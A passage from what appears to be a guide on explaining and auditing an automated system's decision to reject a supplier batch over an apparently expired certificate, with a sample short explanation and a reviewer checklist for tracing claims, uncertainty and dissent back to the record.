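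> We are rejecting this batch because the supplier made it on 9 March, six days after the supplier's certificate appears to have expired. We read the expiry date, 3 March, from a smudged scan and have not checked for a renewal. We would reverse this decision if we had proof that the certificate was renewed before 9 March.

The company could compare the three versions with a test like the one Mayne and colleagues used. Readers would predict what the system would decide if the certificate had expired on 3 April, if the supplier had made the batch on 1 March, or if a module had found a renewal dated 5 March. Someone who had read only the original would have to guess. The short version contains enough to answer all three questions, and at about 50 words it would still fit in a notification.

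An auditor would need the full chain to see where each date came from and which assumptions the system made. The short version leaves out the assumption that this certificate covers this batch, because the quality manager would probably take it for granted. If the supplier has several factories with separate certificates, the short version should include that assumption.

### A checklist for the reviewer

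Before the company sends an explanation, a reviewer can compare it with the record by asking these questions:

| Question | How to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does each claim lead to a source or a stated assumption? | Open the source and find the passage | The text says 3 March, but the certificate says 3 April |
| Does the text state the joining inference? | Find the sentence that explains how the facts combine | It gives both dates but never says that the certificate lapsed before production |
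| Did the module that drew the conclusion have these facts? | Read its recorded input | The expiry date never reached the analyst |
| Does removing or replacing the cited fact change the answer? | Change every copy of the fact and rerun the module several times | The analyst still flags the batch when the expiry date is 3 April |
| Does the text keep the uncertainty? | Compare its wording with the source and the status of each claim | "Appears to have expired" has become "expired" |
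| Does the text keep the dissent? | Search the record for conflicting claims | The archive agent read the date as 3 April, but the text doesn't mention it |
| Does the text add anything? | Match each sentence to an entry in the record | It says that the supplier acted "knowingly" |

A language model could do a first review, but it should answer yes or no and quote the entry it relied on, instead of giving a score. In the poker study, language models that audited players' beliefs about their opponents were right 94.8% to 99.9% of the time about whether a belief was too high or too low. Their numerical scores were much less reliable, and their correlations with the opponents' actual behaviour ranged from 0.12 to 0.72. A person should look at any explanation that fails a check.

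The rerun takes the most work, so the company may want to reserve it for disputed verdicts and a random sample of the others. For verdicts it has not tested, the explanation should present the two dates as the recorded reasons for the rejection, without claiming that they caused it.
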